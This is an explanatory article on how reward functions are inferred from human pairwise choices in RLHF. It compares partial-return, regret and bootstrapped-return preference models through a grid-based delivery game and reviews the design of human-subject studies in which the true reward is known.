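# Human preference elicitation and reward inference in interactive reinforcement learning

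## How a reward function is inferred from people's choices

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step. The rule that sets this number, called the reward function, determines what the agent learns to do. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but many practical tasks have no score, and it is easy to make mistakes when writing one by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where a simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

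A person looks at two examples of behaviour and picks the better one. After many picks, an algorithm estimates the reward function that best accounts for them. Researchers call this preference-based reinforcement learning or, more broadly, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and chatbot developers use a version of it to train language models. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways to supply a reward, including writing a formula, demonstrating the task and specifying a goal state. Comparisons demand less skill than most of these, since the person only has to recognise good behaviour. But each choice carries little information, and the algorithm can use it only by assuming something about how the person made it.

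### Two clips of a delivery vehicle

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues built a small driving game for the experiments with human participants in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026). A delivery vehicle moves one cell at a time over a grid of streets. It loses 1 point for moving onto plain road and 2 for moving onto brick. A coin on the cell adds 1 point and stays there, so at best it cancels the points lost for the move. A roadblock subtracts 1 more point. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the drive.

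Suppose the vehicle stands on a plain road, five moves from the destination. In clip A it turns away and drives three cells, the first two of which hold coins. In clip B it drives three plain cells straight towards the destination. A participant watches both and says which path is better.

In the standard vocabulary, a *state* is the agent's situation, here the vehicle's location. An *action* is one of the four moves. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards until the drive ends. Many tasks shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but the delivery game does not. A *segment* is a short stretch of states and actions, such as clip A, with no rewards attached. Its *partial return* is the sum of the rewards that a given reward function assigns to its steps. This is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for clip A and −3 for clip B.

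*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines two further quantities. The *value of a state* is the expected return from that state onwards under some policy, and the *value of an action* is the expected return from taking that action first and then following the policy. With the best possible driving, the starting cell is worth 46, because the vehicle makes four moves at −1 and then receives the 50. Clip B ends in a state worth 49. Clip A ends in a state worth 45, because the vehicle must come back over the two coins, cross the starting cell and then make the original journey. At the start, driving towards the destination has a value of 46 and turning away has a value of 45.

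### From clicks to a policy

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the procedure into a loop of trajectory collection, preference elicitation, reward inference and policy optimisation. The agent starts by acting at random. The algorithm stores this behaviour and shows a person pairs of segments from it. It fits a reward function to the person's choices, trains the policy to maximise the inferred reward, and then draws new segments from the improved behaviour. Some researchers don't repeat the loop. In the offline setting of *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), the segments come from a fixed collection of recordings, and the agent never acts in the environment while it learns.

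Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and a typical answer took three to five seconds. A contractor could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. The database stored each choice as two weights: (1, 0) for the first clip, (0, 1) for the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. It excluded pairs of clips that contractors could not compare.

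Reward inference needs a *preference model*, a formula that turns a candidate reward function into the probability of each answer. The usual one takes the partial returns R(A) and R(B) and passes their difference through a logistic curve:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Economists and psychologists call it the Luce-Shepard choice rule, and the name "Boltzmann distribution" comes from physics. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If two options have equal partial returns, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. As the gap widens, the probability that the option with the higher return is preferred approaches one.

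The gap between the two clips is −1 − (−3) = 2, so the model gives clip A a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88, and clip B the remaining 0.12.

The algorithm then scores a candidate reward function by its *cross-entropy loss*. With μ₁ and μ₂ as the two stored weights, the loss is

loss = −Σ ( μ₁ log P(A preferred to B) + μ₂ log P(B preferred to A) )

where the sum runs over all the pairs in the database. A choice that the model considered likely adds little to the loss, and a surprising one adds a lot. If the participant picks clip A, this pair contributes −log 0.88, about 0.13. If the participant picks clip B, it contributes about 2.13. A tie contributes the average, 1.13. Minimising the loss amounts to finding the reward function under which the recorded answers are most probable.

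The algorithm does not know what a coin is worth, so it has to compare candidates. Suppose the participant picked clip B, and suppose for simplicity that only the coin's reward is in doubt:

| Candidate reward for a coin | Partial return of A | Partial return of B | Probability of choosing B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (the true value) | −1 | −3 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 0 | −3 | −3 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
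| −1 | −5 | −3 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The candidate that best fits this evidence is the one in which coins reduce the reward. Yet the participant may like coins and have chosen clip B because it brings the vehicle close to the destination. The formula adds up only what happens inside the clip, so it cannot account for that reason, and the fit wrongly attributes the choice to the coins. More data from similar pairs would not correct this error, because participants who look ahead all depart from the formula in the same direction, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out over many answers.

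Two adjustments to the formula account for noise, but neither solves this problem. The first is a temperature, a positive number that divides the gap before the logistic curve is applied. At a temperature of 2, the probability of choosing clip A falls from 0.88 to 0.73, and at 0.5 it rises to 0.98. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) mostly leaves the temperature out because multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect. The second adjustment is a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which Christiano and colleagues assumed because people keep making mistakes even when one clip is far better. This keeps every probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so no single answer can add more than about 3 to the loss.

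### What "preference" can refer to

In the example, "preference" could mean three things, and much of the confusion in this field comes from not distinguishing them. The first is the participant's liking for coins and arrivals, which is a reward function. The second is the habit of judging a path by where it leads, which is a rule that turns the reward function into a choice. The third is the click on clip B, which is a recorded choice and all that the algorithm receives. A preference model is a guess about the rule, and the inferred reward is an estimate of the participant's reward function that assumes the guess is right.

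Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rely on this separation. They try to change the rule participants apply without changing the reward function, and they can check the result because they teach every participant the game's rewards beforehand.

Outside such an experiment, researchers have no known reward function to check the inferred one against, and a person may not have a settled one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. In two datasets of human judgements used in language-model research, they found that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people probably do have stable preferences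 where one response is clearly better than another. Their concern is with contested, value-laden questions, which are very different from judgements about a vehicle on a grid. Still, where a person has no settled preference, a better model of how preferences lead to choices cannot recover one.

The separation also lets an experimenter judge the choices and the inferred reward by different standards. The standard for the choices is a *target preference model*. The experimenter gives this model the true rewards and measures how well it predicts what participants clicked, which is their *conformity* to the model. The standard for the inferred reward is the *ground-truth reward*. The experimenter measures how close the inferred reward is to it, or how well a vehicle drives after training on the inferred reward. Success on one standard does not guarantee success on the other. Participants could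 follow the partial-return formula faithfully through a hundred pairs of clips, but if no clip contained a roadblock, the algorithm still could not infer the penalty for one. Choices that fit the formula only loosely may also be good enough to train a vehicle to reach its destination.

### From human trainers to comparisons

In the earliest interactive systems, people supplied the reward directly. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) reviews several, including robotic and simulated dogs that learned tricks through a version of clicker training, and Cobot, a software agent in the online community LambdaMOO that received its reward from users there. Most such systems treated human feedback exactly like feedback from the environment.

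Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab doubted that people give feedback in that way. Their best-known account appeared in 2008, but *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) had already reported the main observations. Eighteen people taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. They could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time, and could click on an object to attach the reward to it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, and the learning algorithm applied them to what Sophie had just done. Even so, 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, when Sophie had done nothing with it to deserve praise. The researchers concluded that people were pointing out what she should pick up next.

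Participants also gave mostly positive rewards (69.8% on average), and most did so even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing much right. They gave more rewards per action as the session went on, apparently because they had begun to see an effect, but the algorithm would have gained more from early feedback. All but one participant taught Sophie the task, so the mismatch slowed learning without preventing it. The study was small, and a software error cut four sessions short. *Sophie's Kitchen*, MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, reports that an agent redesigned around these habits learned faster.

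Knox and Stone interpreted human feedback differently. They also made a fairly strong assumption about people, that a trainer who praises a move has usually thought about its consequences already. If so, an algorithm that adds up praise far into the future counts those consequences twice. Their system, TAMER, therefore learned to predict the trainer's feedback and took the action with the highest prediction.

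Comparisons were expected to make the person's job simpler. By 2012, several groups had learned from them, mostly in small problems and in one case with simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots, using neural networks for both the policy and the reward function. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method used the logistic formula over partial returns, which *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* still describes as the common choice. Christiano and colleagues noted that their clips generally began in different states, which makes it harder to know what a person is comparing, but showed that the algorithm worked despite this. Good performance on those tasks is evidence that the formula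 was adequate there, but only weak evidence that people add up rewards in their heads.

### Changing the model or changing the answers

If people choose by one rule and the algorithm assumes another, a researcher can try to model people's choices more accurately. In 2022, Knox and colleagues replaced partial return with regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best available decisions, and found that regret predicted human choices more accurately. This approach has the advantage that nobody needs to be taught anything. But people differ from one another and respond to influences that are hard to formalize, so some mismatch between the model and their choices will remain. An accurate model may also be hard to compute with or need far more data than a simpler one.

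The alternative is to help people answer in the way the algorithm assumes. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) contrasted the two approaches and observed that earlier research had concentrated on improving the learner. In their first experiment, 24 people used examples to teach a robot the concept of a "house", a pink triangle on top of a square. The most efficient method is to show one house and then another that differs in every irrelevant feature, but only 2 of the 24 gave an example that informative. In a second experiment, some participants read a three-step description of the efficient method before teaching, and they then taught much faster.

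Comparing segments of behaviour is harder than labelling examples of a house, where the teacher knows exactly what the right answer is. Knox and colleagues nonetheless suspected that people could judge a segment by either its outcome or the quality of its decisions, and that training or interface design could influence which they used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues followed up on this idea with displays, lessons and reworded questions. Such help takes participants time and effort, and is worthwhile only if it changes how they answer without changing what they want.

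## What people are assumed to compare

Partial return cannot account for a participant who likes coins but picks the clip that ends nearer the destination. Two other scores can replace partial return in the logistic formula. Both count what can happen after the clip as well as the points inside it, but they treat luck differently.

### Three scores for a segment

Let r_t be the reward at step t of a segment that begins in state s_0 and stops in state s_end. V*(s) is the value of state s, and Q*(s, a) the value of taking action a in it, if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. The three scores are:

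Partial return = Σ r_t

Regret = Σ [ V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) ]

Change in expected return = Σ r_t + V*(s_end) − V*(s_0)

Each term of the regret sum is the value that one action gave away. It is zero if the action was among the best available and positive otherwise. Change in expected return measures how much better or worse things turned out than the agent could expect at the start, counting both the points collected and the prospects at the end. Each score goes into the same logistic curve, but regret goes in with its sign reversed, because less of it is better:

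P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

In a *deterministic* environment, each action has only one possible result, so Q*(s_t, a_t) equals r_t + V*(s_{t+1}). When this is substituted into the regret sum, the intermediate state values cancel, leaving V*(s_0) − Σ r_t − V*(s_end). This is the negative of the change in expected return, so the two models give identical probabilities in deterministic environments.

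Partial return agrees with the other two scores only in a narrower case. If two segments start in the same state and both run to the end of the task, the starting values cancel and there is no future reward left to count. In a deterministic game, all three scores therefore predict the same choices between two complete drives from the same cell, but partial return can predict different choices when the segments are excerpts.

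### A worked example

A vehicle stands five steps from its goal. Every step costs 1, except the last, which brings 50. Segment A moves three steps closer and segment B moves three steps away. (In the earlier pair of clips, it was clip A that turned away.)

The start state has a value of 46. Segment A stops two steps from the goal, in a state with a value of 49, and segment B stops eight steps from it, in a state with a value of 43. Both have a partial return of −3, so under the partial-return model each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The regret of A is 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0. The regret of B is 46 − (−3 + 43) = 6, because each of its three steps adds 1 for taking it and 1 for having to undo it. Under the regret model, the probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + exp(−6)), or about 0.998.

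Suppose we add a coin worth 1, which the vehicle can collect only once, to B's path. Fetching it takes at least two extra steps, so the best plan from the start is still to ignore it, and the start is still worth 46.

| | Partial return of A | Partial return of B | Partial-return model | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coin | −3 | −3 | 0.5 for each | 0 | 6 | 0.998 for A |
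| Coin on B's path | −3 | −2 | 0.73 for B | 0 | 5 | 0.993 for A |

By the same arithmetic, the clip in which the delivery vehicle turned away to drive over two coins has a regret of 2, and the direct clip has a regret of 0. The regret model gives the direct clip a 0.88 probability of being preferred, the same probability that the partial-return model gave the other clip. An algorithm that assumes regret therefore doesn't have to infer that the participant dislikes coins.

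Knox and colleagues give a starker example, in which one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first car because it has lost no points so far.

### The lottery ticket

Regret and change in expected return differ when outcomes are random. For example, suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a 1% chance of paying 100. If nothing else follows, a buyer loses 1 on average, so the best decision is not to buy.

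| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and win | 98 | 98 | 1 |
| Buy and lose | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Don't buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Winning beats losing by a wide margin on the first two scores. Regret is the same for the winner and the loser because they made the same mistake, and the regret model gives a probability of 0.73 that the person who kept the money is preferred to the winner. Both judgments are reasonable, since the first two scores measure how things went and regret measures whether the decision was sound. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that a researcher might deliberately collect both kinds of judgment, since together they hold more information than either alone.

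Luck affects the three scores differently when it changes the agent's position instead of its points. In a version of the delivery game with tunnels, a vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out at a random exit. A lucky exit near the destination raises the change in expected return, adds nothing to the partial return, and does not affect the regret of having entered.

### Which score fits real choices

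In their 2022 study, formally published in 2024, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid them $5 each. Participants learned the delivery game with its rewards given in dollars, drove the vehicle on practice maps, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments from a ten-by-ten map. They could answer left, right, "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. Because the game was deterministic, the study could not separate regret from change in expected return.

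The researchers excluded 58 people who did poorly on a quiz about the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 choices. Neither model predicts a preference for hitting a sheep, so the exclusions do not obviously bias the comparison, but the results describe only the third of recruits who understood the game and paid attention.

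Each model then predicted held-out choices from the true rewards. The last column shows the average loss converted back into a probability.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Weighted mix of starting value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 0.58 |

Regret predicts best, but no model comes close to predicting individual answers, partly because of how the test was designed. Every "same" answer has a loss of at least 0.69 under any of these models, and the researchers chose many pairs because partial return and regret disagreed about them. The gap between those two models could differ on randomly chosen pairs.

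The weighted mix is the most informative row. The regret model gives the starting value, partial return and end value weights of −1, 1 and 1, while the partial return model gives them weights of 0, 1 and 0. The best-fitting weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94, so participants counted where a segment ended almost as heavily as the points inside it, but gave only about half as much weight to where it began as the regret model does. In a separate check, choices still tracked the change in state value among pairs with the same gap in partial return. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, improved none of the models.

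Inferring a reward function from regret is difficult because V* and Q* depend on the rewards being inferred, so in principle the algorithm must solve the whole task again for each candidate reward function. Knox and colleagues instead prepared a library of policies, each optimal for one of 70 randomly generated reward functions, and approximated V* and Q* for each candidate by the highest values that any policy in the library achieved under it. To keep the answer out of the library, they removed every policy that was optimal for the true rewards.

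They then split the human choices into equal portions and inferred a reward function from each. With about 180 choices or more per portion, both models always led to near-optimal driving (a normalised return above 0.9). With roughly 18 to 90 choices, the regret model did so more often, though at the smallest size the difference in normalised return was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). On other maps with the same rewards, the regret model did as well or better at every portion size.

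The choice of model affects more than the amount of data needed. These figures come from two rounds of choices, and the researchers ran the second only because partial return had failed on the first. With the 1,437 first-round choices alone, the regret model reached a normalised return of 0.999, while the partial-return model reached −12.7, far worse than driving at random.

Later work relies heavily on this study. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites it to justify generating simulated human answers from change in expected return, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that people without special training leaned towards regret, but the two teams share members and both used small grid games, so the evidence is narrow for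 a general claim about how people judge behaviour.

### What unlimited answers would reveal

The collapse to −12.7 came from a limit on what partial-return choices can reveal, however much data is collected. This is a problem of *identifiability*. Knox and colleagues imagine a person who compares every possible pair of segments of a given length, infinitely often. A preference model is identifiable if every reward function that best explains those answers has the same optimal policies as the true reward function.

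If people compare segments by regret, unlimited comparisons reveal which actions are best in each state. Segments made up entirely of best actions have zero regret, the lowest possible, so they rank at the top. Any reward function that reproduces all the choices must put the same segments at the top, so the same behaviour is best under it. The proof does not need the logistic curve, only that people choose the lower-regret segment more than half the time and split evenly when regrets are equal. The result covers the best behaviour in that environment and does not guarantee that the point values themselves can be recovered.

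Partial return fails in tasks whose episodes can vary in length. In the worked example without the coin, adding 2 to the reward for every step raises both partial returns from −3 to +3, so the gap between them stays at zero and the predicted choices do not change. The same constant cancels for any two segments of equal length. But each ordinary step now earns 1 point, so the best policy is to drive around forever instead of going to the goal. No number of comparisons between equal-length segments can rule out this reward function. Regret avoids this problem because a constant that changes which actions are best also changes the regrets.

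If every run of a task lasts equally long, the constant is harmless because it adds the same amount to every run. Otherwise, the researcher can include segments that finish early and fix the reward after the finish at zero. A drive that ends after one step then includes the constant once and a three-step drive includes it three times, so it no longer cancels when the two are compared. The second round of the study included such pairs, and when Knox and colleagues removed only those pairs, the normalised return fell back to −12.7. However, this remedy assumes that people also count the time after arrival as worth nothing, and someone who imagines the van setting off on another paid delivery may not.

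When results depend on chance, preferences between outcomes can fail to show which decision is right. Suppose the agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins w or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is the right decision if w is above 10. A perfectly consistent person who judges by outcomes prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, whether w is 9 or 11, so their choices don't reveal the right decision. A person who judges decisions would rank both results of the gamble above the safe option when w is 11 and below it when w is 9. Judging by change in expected return has the same limitation here as judging by partial return.

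Human error can help close this gap. If people err as the logistic curve describes, how often they choose the worse outcome shows how much worse it is. But the inference then depends on people's mistakes following that exact pattern, and the curve is nearly flat for large differences. In one simulation with a prize of 1,000 and a loss of 50, learning from partial-return choices led to near-optimal behaviour in none of ten maps, even with logistic errors, while learning from regret-based choices did so in all ten. With a prize of 100 and a loss of 1,000, logistic errors were enough to make learning from partial-return choices work.

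### When the person is wrong about what comes next

Regret is defined using V* and Q*, the true optimal values, so the model makes the strong assumption that people know how the environment works and recognise good decisions when they see them. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a score between partial return and regret that requires evaluators to understand only how the environment behaves under the policy they are judging. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) relaxes the assumption further by allowing people to be mistaken.

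Their example is a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. One segment takes it to the left edge, away from the treasure, and the other moves it closer. Someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer the first segment. If the grid does not wrap around, an algorithm that uses the correct dynamics and assumes that the person knows them too can explain this choice through regret only by inferring a large reward at the left edge. The person chose the segment because of a false belief about the grid, but the algorithm treats the choice as evidence of what the person wants.

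Marklund and Van Roy replace the true value of the final state with the person's own estimate of it:

Bootstrapped return = Σ r_t + V(s_end)

The algorithm infers both r and V from the choices. It can separate them because a reward counts every time a segment passes through a state, while V counts only where the segment stops. In the example, the left edge gets a high V and no reward. In chess, a person may keep choosing excerpts in which the opponent loses the queen, and the algorithm can attribute this to the person expecting a win rather than to a reward for capturing queens.

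A theorem supports the idea under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function captures how the person ranks endless futures. The second is that the person compares segments by imagining how each would continue, using one consistent set of beliefs about the agent and the world. These beliefs may be wrong, but they must imply that the starting point stops mattering in the long run. Under these assumptions, some pair of r and V reproduces the person's preferences between segments, and the r in any such pair gives the same ranking of endless futures as the person's.

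To see how much data this takes, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both, even though they chose differently. When the two segments in each pair ended in different states, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger anticipated values slowed learning. Pairs that ended in the same state sped it up, because V then cancels. The simulated people followed the model exactly, so the experiment shows that the inference works if people choose this way, but it doesn't test whether real people do.

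Bootstrapped return includes the older scores as special cases. When V is zero, it equals partial return. When V equals V* and both segments start in the same place, it gives the same choices as change in expected return. When the segments start in different places, the choices can differ, because bootstrapped return leaves out the starting value. The weight of −0.53 on the starting value in the human data is about halfway between leaving it out and counting it fully. Knox and colleagues tested a model with the true V* and no starting value on their human choices, and the regret model matched or beat it at inferring rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) nonetheless uses the bootstrapped return formula to combine rewards received with rewards the person anticipates.

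### Single replies and long tasks

Comparisons for training chatbots usually have a simpler form. The annotator reads a prompt and picks the better of two replies. In the vocabulary of segments, the conversation so far is the state, a whole reply is the action, and each segment is one step long. (The model produces its reply piece by piece, but the annotator judges the finished text.) For replies 1 and 2 to the same prompt s, the starting value cancels:

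regret(2) − regret(1) = Q*(s, reply 1) − Q*(s, reply 2)

If the exchange ends with the reply, Q* is the reward for that reply, so the regret model and the partial-return model become the same formula.

If the conversation continues, the two models of the annotator differ. For example, one reply might ask which operating system the user has, while the other guesses. The question solves nothing by itself, so its immediate reward may be low, but an annotator who looks ahead might prefer it because it may lead to a better conversation. But the usual algorithm is the same under either model. It fits one number to each pair of prompt and reply, so that differences between the numbers predict the annotator's choices, and then trains the chatbot to give replies with high numbers.

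With one-step segments, assuming that people compare regret rather than reward changes only the meaning of the number learned for each action. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if the number is a reward, picking the action with the highest one is justified only when the discount factor is zero, so that later rewards count for nothing. The researcher cannot infer the right discount factor from people's choices, because a one-step segment has no later reward to discount. Under regret, the number is an *advantage*, Q* − V*, which already includes future rewards, so picking the highest is correct for any discount factor.

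In the talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) suggested that annotators do give regret-based answers and that this helps explain why the training works. That may be true, but an algorithm's success is not evidence for one account over another when both lead to the same algorithm. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) bases a training method on regret, on the premise that people judge a reply against better ones they imagine. This argument about how to interpret feedback also needs evidence about annotators.

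The models' predictions differ again when a segment contains several replies. If the discount factor stays at zero, partial return ignores every reply after the first, which makes no sense for someone who has read them all. *InterMT* (2025), a project on conversations that mix text and images, trains reward models on comparisons between alternative replies after a shared history and between complete conversations that began with the same question. Nothing remains to anticipate at the end of a complete conversation, so partial return and change in expected return give the same prediction. Regret can still differ, because the user's messages depend partly on luck. The predictions should differ most for excerpts of unfinished work, such as an hour from the middle of a week-long software project. As of April 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues knew of no wide use of multi-turn comparisons in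 training.

### What the formulas leave out

The three models in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments differ only in the score. The researchers set aside risk aversion, irrationality and uncertainty, each of which can distort the inferred reward. The gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 gains half a point on average, but a cautious person may well prefer the safe option. An algorithm that assumes regret would treat this choice as evidence that the prize is worth less than 10.

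*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this mismatch for robots that move among people, where collisions are rare but serious. It replaces average outcomes with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people give rare bad events too much weight and feel losses more strongly than gains. In preliminary experiments with risk-sensitive choices, algorithms based on this model inferred much better reward functions than those based on averages. As with bootstrapped return, the result shows how much a mismatch would harm reward inference if people do weigh outcomes this way.

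A discount factor shrinks later rewards by a fixed proportion at each step, but Knox and colleagues note that psychologists and economists have firmly established that people do not usually discount this way. The formulas also give zero probability to the answer "same", although the interface offers it.

Knox and colleagues pooled the choices of 50 participants and fitted one formula to all of them. They acknowledge that pooling is a convenient simplification, but it hides differences between people and makes the half-weight on the starting value hard to interpret. Participants may typically have given the starting value half the weight it has in regret, or some may have counted it fully and others not at all. In the second case, the formula would not describe any of the participants.

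## Designing and scoring a study in which the true reward is known

Knox and colleagues could compare regret with partial return only because they had taught participants the value of a coin, and so knew what it was worth to them. They describe this as a common pattern in studies of algorithms that learn from human judgement. The experimenter teaches participants a measure of success, gives them an incentive to pursue it, or both. The algorithm then learns from the participants' judgements without access to the measure, which the experimenter uses to score the algorithm's output.

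A researcher who doesn't know the true reward can test whether the inferred reward predicts new choices, but a wrong reward can pass this test. For instance, the mistaken penalty for coins would correctly predict many choices, and only a researcher who knows that the person likes coins can see the error.

### Teaching people what a delivery is worth

The instructions for the delivery game do not use the words "reward" or "return". Participants are told that the aim is to get the best financial result for the vehicle. Each practice map teaches one or two rules, for example that driving into a house or off the edge of the map uses fuel without moving the vehicle. In the version run by Knox and colleagues, participants finished by driving twice on the ten-by-ten map that supplied the clips.

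The researchers wanted a game in which people could easily recognise bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells. This makes the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people can tell the best actions from the rest.

The baseline question for comparing clips is "Which path do you prefer?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked every group "Which shows better behavior?" in their first experiment, but later refined the wording. The original question arguably encourages people to judge the driver's decisions, which would favour regret in all groups, including the control.

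After the comparisons, participants take a quiz on the goal of the game, the effect of hitting a sheep, a house or a roadblock, and whether running into a roadblock or entering a brick area is ever a good choice. One wrong answer about the goal is to collect as many coins as possible, a natural mistake for anyone who has played other video games.

### Looser ways to fix the target

The delivery game's price list has six entries, which most people can learn in a few minutes. In studies of robots and chatbots, researchers have often given participants something less exact.

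In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recruited 25 people on a university campus to compare robot paths drawn as arrows. The task instructions said that a tabletop robot should avoid passing over electronics, that a delivery robot should avoid asphalt roads, and that crossing grass might be less energy efficient. To score the inferred rewards, the researchers turned these instructions into weights: −5 for distance on asphalt, −2 for distance on grass and −1 for path length, with smaller penalties for other surfaces.

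The instructions do not specify whether grass is 40% as bad as asphalt or only 10%. A participant who considered grass almost harmless could follow them and still lower the measured accuracy. Tung and colleagues suggest that a few outliers in the tabletop task came from people who did not follow the instructions, but people who followed them and assumed different weights could produce the same pattern.

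Examples can supply some of the missing information. In a user study with a robot that carries coffee, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gave participants four objectives. The robot should avoid tilting the mug, remain near the table, and keep its distance from both the laptop and the person. Participants also saw three movements chosen under the ground-truth reward before answering ten comparisons for each of two tasks. Such movements can show how far the robot should stray from the table to avoid the laptop, which the list of objectives doesn't specify, but three examples are still compatible with many weightings of the objectives.

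Giving participants a persona to role-play specifies the target even less precisely. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that uses a few comparisons to pick the AI-generated text or image that suits a particular user. Half of the 960 participants role-played a person from a short description, and the other half followed their own tastes. A persona has no numerical reward function, so the participants judged whether the method's final pick was better than a default response.

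This design usefully includes people's own preferences as a comparison. At the end of the session, participants with a persona favoured the method's pick over the default 89% of the time for food advice and 90% for images, compared with 86% and 82% for participants without one. The standard errors are about three points, so these gaps could be due to chance, and a simpler method that chose its comparisons at random showed no consistent difference. If the gaps are real, studies with assigned preferences make algorithms look somewhat better than they would with people's own.

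### Does a taught reward behave like a person's own values?

The delivery game's reward function is the same for everyone, does not change during the session, and adds up its parts. People's own wishes may have none of these properties. The algorithm that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is exactly the form of reward they taught. Their study therefore excludes errors that would arise if a person's values had a different form, so its results are closer to a best case than to a forecast of how well reward inference would work on people's own values.

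Participants may also understand the taught reward without adopting it. They received a fixed payment, so they gained nothing from the vehicle's profits. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives a small example of people not judging by a reward they could see. Five volunteers compared clips of simulated behaviour, with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In one kind of comparison, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. The researchers had offered the totals only as a reference for ambiguous pairs, so the volunteers were free to disregard them.

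In the delivery game, a vehicle on a grid has fewer ways to look clumsy, though some people may dislike seeing it double back, regardless of the effect on reward. They would seem to depart from the target preference model when they are in fact applying a different reward function. The quiz cannot detect this because it tests only whether people know the rules.

Teaching participants a reward function works well for testing whether an intervention changes how people turn known rewards into choices. It is a poor test of whether the same intervention would leave their real values unchanged, because few people have strong values about delivery vehicles.

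### Making the groups comparable

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran three main experiments. They showed people the partial return or regret of each clip in the first, trained people to choose by one of these scores in the second, and changed only the question in the third. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to a partial-return, regret or control group, so only chance determined whether one group started with more careful people than another.

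To attribute a difference to the intervention, the researcher also needs a control group that differs from the others in only one respect. During practice in the display experiment, all three groups saw the score, the best possible score and the "opportunity cost", the study's everyday name for regret. The groups differed only in what appeared beside the clips when they made their choices.

The training experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of training, because the groups also answered different questions. The control group answered the baseline question, the partial-return group answered "which path has the highest score so far?", and the regret group answered a similar question about the "biggest possible final score". Any effect therefore comes from the training and the question together. Adding a group that received the training but answered the baseline question would separate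 the two. The control group also saw the "score so far" during practice, with the same explanation as the partial-return group. If this nudged the control group's preferences towards partial return, the experiment would understate the effect of partial-return training.

#### Which pairs of clips to show

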